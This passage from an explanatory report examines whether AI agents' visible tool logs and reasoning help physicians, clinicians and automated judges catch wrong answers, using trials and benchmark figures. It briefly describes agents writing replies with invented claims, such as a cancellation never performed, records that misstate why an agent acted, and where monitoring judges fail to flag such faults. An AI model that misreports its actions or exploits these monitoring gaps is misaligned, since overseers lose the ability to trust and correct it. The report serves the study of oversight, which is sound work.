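The persuasive record would probably score better in a survey, because the manager accepts more proposals with it, but she also makes more mistakes. With the informative record, she accepts about as many proposals as before, and nearly all of them are right.

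The main measure is the gap between the share of right proposals the reviewer accepts and the share of wrong proposals she accepts. The gap is 50 percentage points without a record, 17.5 with the persuasive record and 80 with the informative one. Extra trust helps only when the agent is right, so a useful record must also lower her trust when the agent is wrong.

### A trial with a false record

To test a record this way, the shop could randomly assign staff to three groups. All would judge the same 20 old complaints, with a right proposal for half and a wrong one for the rest. The no-record group would see only the complaint and the proposal. The real-record group would also see the agent's log. The false-record group would instead see a false log of the same length and format, supporting the same proposal. For instance, if the real log gives a probability of 0.52 that the policy covers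 the damage, the false one might give 0.93 and add a question about the stitching that the agent never considered.

The false record is there because a real record could help for reasons unrelated to its content, such as making people spend longer on each case. The results for wrong proposals would separate the possibilities:

| Wrong proposals accepted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewest with the real record, most with the false one | Reviewers use the content, and true content helps them |
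| Equally more with either record than with none | Any record persuades |
| Equally fewer with either record than with none | Having a log to read makes people more careful, whatever it contains |
| About the same in all three groups | Reviewers ignore the record or don't need it |

The same staff could then do the other two tasks. A false record should make their predictions of the agent's behavior worse. If it doesn't, they were probably predicting from common sense.

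About 30 people per group would be enough to detect a fairly large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 25% in the share of wrong proposals accepted, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 150 independent decisions on wrong proposals. But one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each person judges 10 wrong proposals and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, each group needs about 285 decisions, and 30 people would provide 300.

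Staff who notice that half of the proposals are wrong will be more suspicious than they are at work. Making only one proposal in 20 wrong would be more realistic, but the test would need ten times as many decisions to include the same number of wrong proposals.

### Physicians who could see an agent's tool calls

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied how visible tool use and evidence affect doctors' trust. Three physicians from different American health systems judged 315 cases from examinations and textbooks, each with a medical image. The agent was o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with tools for searching the literature, analyzing images and calculating clinical scores. The researchers chose o3 because newer models hide details of their tool use from users. They compared it with o3 with its tools switched off and with GPT-4o,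 an older model that answered without showing any reasoning.

For each case, a physician compared the reasoning of the two versions of o3 without knowing which was which. The physician also ranked the three systems' final answers by how willing they were to adopt them. Each system could name up to five possibilities, and its answer counted as right if it included the reference answer.

The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 265 cases (84%). They ranked its answer first in 49% of cases, compared with 32% for o3 without tools and 19% for GPT-4o. The researchers found in the notes and tool logs that the most common reason for preferring the agent's reasoning was that it cited literature or guidelines (119 cases).

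One case shows how such a record could help. A woman with poorly controlled asthma had a very fast heartbeat, and the model without tools recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. The agent began with the same idea, looked up whether adenosine is safe in asthma, found a guideline advising against it and changed its recommendation to verapamil. A doctor who reads the record can check that guideline.

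The study also measured over-reliance, which it defined as ranking a wrong answer first:

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Cases answered correctly | 35% | 22% |
| Right answers ranked first | 95% | 47% |
| Wrong answers ranked first | 24% | 27% |

The gap between right and wrong answers is 71 points with tools and 20 without, so the physicians' trust seems to have matched correctness much more closely when the agent used tools. But the design doesn't show that the visible record caused this. The two versions gave different answers, and no group of physicians saw the agent's answers without its record. A cardiologist who already knows that verapamil is the right drug would rank it first without reading how the agent found it.

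The ranking also distorts the figures. When both versions of o3 were right, only one could come first, and the other counted as a right answer that the physician distrusted. When all three answers were wrong, one still had to come first, and this counted as over-reliance even if the physician would have rejected all three.

The judgments of the reasoning are more worrying. The physicians compared the agent's reasoning with the other version's and could reject both. They preferred the agent's reasoning in 265 cases, but only 110 of its answers were right, so they must have preferred it in at least 155 of the 205 cases (76%) where its answer was wrong. Their own medical knowledge, rather than the visible reasoning, may therefore have stopped them from ranking more of those wrong answers first.

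Yan and colleagues conclude that transparency alone does not prevent over-reliance. Adding a group that saw the same answers without the reasoning would show whether the record reduced or increased over-reliance.

### The clinicians who reviewed Decision2Care

Bao and colleagues had three intensive-care clinicians review Decision2Care's predictions of death, but not its diagnoses. Each clinician assessed the same 72 cases, which gave 216 reviews. They first made their own prediction from all the available records. Then they saw the agent's prediction, which records it had read and the probabilities of its actions. They did not see what had happened to the patient at either stage.

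The clinicians rated the prediction as at least defensible in 182 reviews (84%), meaning they gave it 3 ("defensible, I would differ") or higher on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 in 58% of reviews. The share rated at least defensible ranged from 69% to 93% across clinicians.

The researchers had deliberately included many wrong predictions, 33 of the 72. Even if reviewers rated the correct predictions as defensible in all 117 reviews, they must have done the same in at least 65 of the 99 reviews of wrong predictions. Those ratings may have been reasonable, since some patients survive against the odds, and in 20 of the 33 cases at least two of the three clinicians had predicted the wrong outcome themselves. But a "defensible" rating evidently does little to distinguish the agent's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

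The reviews measure how reasonable the predictions looked to three experts, who were also co-authors of the paper. They don't measure whether the record was useful, because every reviewer saw the record and none of them made a second prediction after reading it. If half of the reviewers had seen only the agent's prediction, and all of them had then revised their own predictions, the study could have measured how much the record improved their judgment.

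The clinicians did use the record to criticize the agent's choice of evidence, which they could not have done from the prediction alone. They found an unnecessary step in 122 reviews, including all 21 reviews of patients with pulmonary embolism, and in 20 reviews they found that the agent had not read an essential record. These criticisms could be valuable if predictions are more often wrong when the agent leaves an essential record unread, but the paper does not report whether they were.

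The prospective studies that Bao and colleagues call for should measure whether the record changes clinicians' decisions and whether it improves them. The agent's four confident errors would make good test cases because a hospital relying on the confidence threshold would never have sent them to a doctor.

### Scoring faithfulness by reading

Some researchers have people rate the record itself. In *AlphaQuanter*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that looks up prices, news and company data before deciding to buy, sell or hold a stock. To measure the "faithfulness" of its records, they compared the trained agent on 50 inputs with an untrained version and with a team of agents that debate each trade. Three raters who held or were studying for doctorates scored every output from 0 to 2 on three criteria.

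| | Team of agents | Untrained agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls match the stated plan | 1.20 | 1.38 | 1.70 |
| Tool results support the main claims | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| The record is concise | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1.68 |
| Average | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.56 |

The raters agreed well with one another, but their ratings don't measure faithfulness in the sense used here. The criteria cover whether a record is coherent, supported by evidence and short. A rater can confirm that the price trend supports a decision to buy, but not that the agent bought because of the trend. To test that, the researchers would have to change the prices the agent received and see whether it still bought the stock.

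Conciseness accounts for almost half of the trained agent's advantage over the untrained one. The training penalized reasoning outside a target length and too many tool calls, so part of the improvement in "faithfulness" is in something the researchers directly rewarded. Support from tool results, the criterion that matters most to someone checking a trade, barely improved.

### Automated reviewers

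People can't read every record, so developers also have language models grade agents' runs. Such a grader, usually called a judge, can detect problems that a check of the final answer misses.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, built TRACE to judge agents' runs. It collects the tool calls and their results in a list, then uses a language model to determine which results the final answer needed, whether earlier results support each of the agent's written thoughts, and whether the agent tried something sensible when a tool failed. To test TRACE, they planted flaws in good runs. Using Claude Sonnet 4, TRACE correctly classified 95% of thoughts as supported or unsupported, compared with 90% when the same model was given the plain log.

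TRACE also found differences between agents with similar accuracy. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini both got about 53% of a set of tasks right. When a tool was unavailable, GPT-4.1 found a sensible alternative 81% of the time, compared with 63% for o3-mini. However, o3-mini wrote fewer unsupported thoughts.

These checks test whether the evidence supports the agent's stated reasons, but not whether the agent relied on them. If the shop's agent writes that the policy covers faulty stitching, TRACE can confirm this from the policy, even if the agent really paid because the customer demanded a refund. TRACE can also err by counting a thought as unsupported when it uses a true fact from the model's memory.

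In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested the judges themselves, with a design that would also suit human reviewers. A scripted agent handled refund requests correctly at a simulated support desk. Mohammadi then created 300 faulty runs by changing one step in each, and paired each with a fault-free version. In 200 of these faulty runs, the fault left the final reply unchanged, for example when the agent paid the right amount without checking that the customer was eligible.

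A judge that read only the request and the reply could not detect these faults, because that text was identical in each faulty run and its clean twin. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on the type, and flagged the clean twins just as often. When the same model read every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 clean runs.

A trial with people should likewise subtract the rate at which reviewers flag clean runs from the rate at which they flag the faulty versions, and no reviewer should see both versions of a run. It should also tell reviewers clearly what to check. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only about the reply, the judge still caught every refund that was for the wrong amount or lacked the eligibility check, but only 6 of 50 cases where the agent had looked up the order twice instead of reading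 the policy.

The judge that checked every step still missed most of the invented promises in the replies. Mohammadi added one to the reply in each of 50 runs, such as a claim to have canceled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge flagged nine of them, and eight of those nine had the same wording.

The judge also did worse on faults that arose naturally. When a language model ran the support desk for 60 requests, a program found faults in 13 runs. The step-checking judge flagged six of these and missed seven, all of which ended too early with a reply that sounded like a solution. A reviewer trial should therefore include some natural faults, which someone has to label first. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool for labeling agents' steps, in which a model can suggest labels for a person to correct. Two models agreed on 91% of 22 labels,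 but they could make the same mistakes, so people should decide the final labels.

Even a perfect judge of this kind, or a doctor who read every line, would miss an influence that leaves no trace in the log, such as the invented model's reliance on a hospital's stamp.
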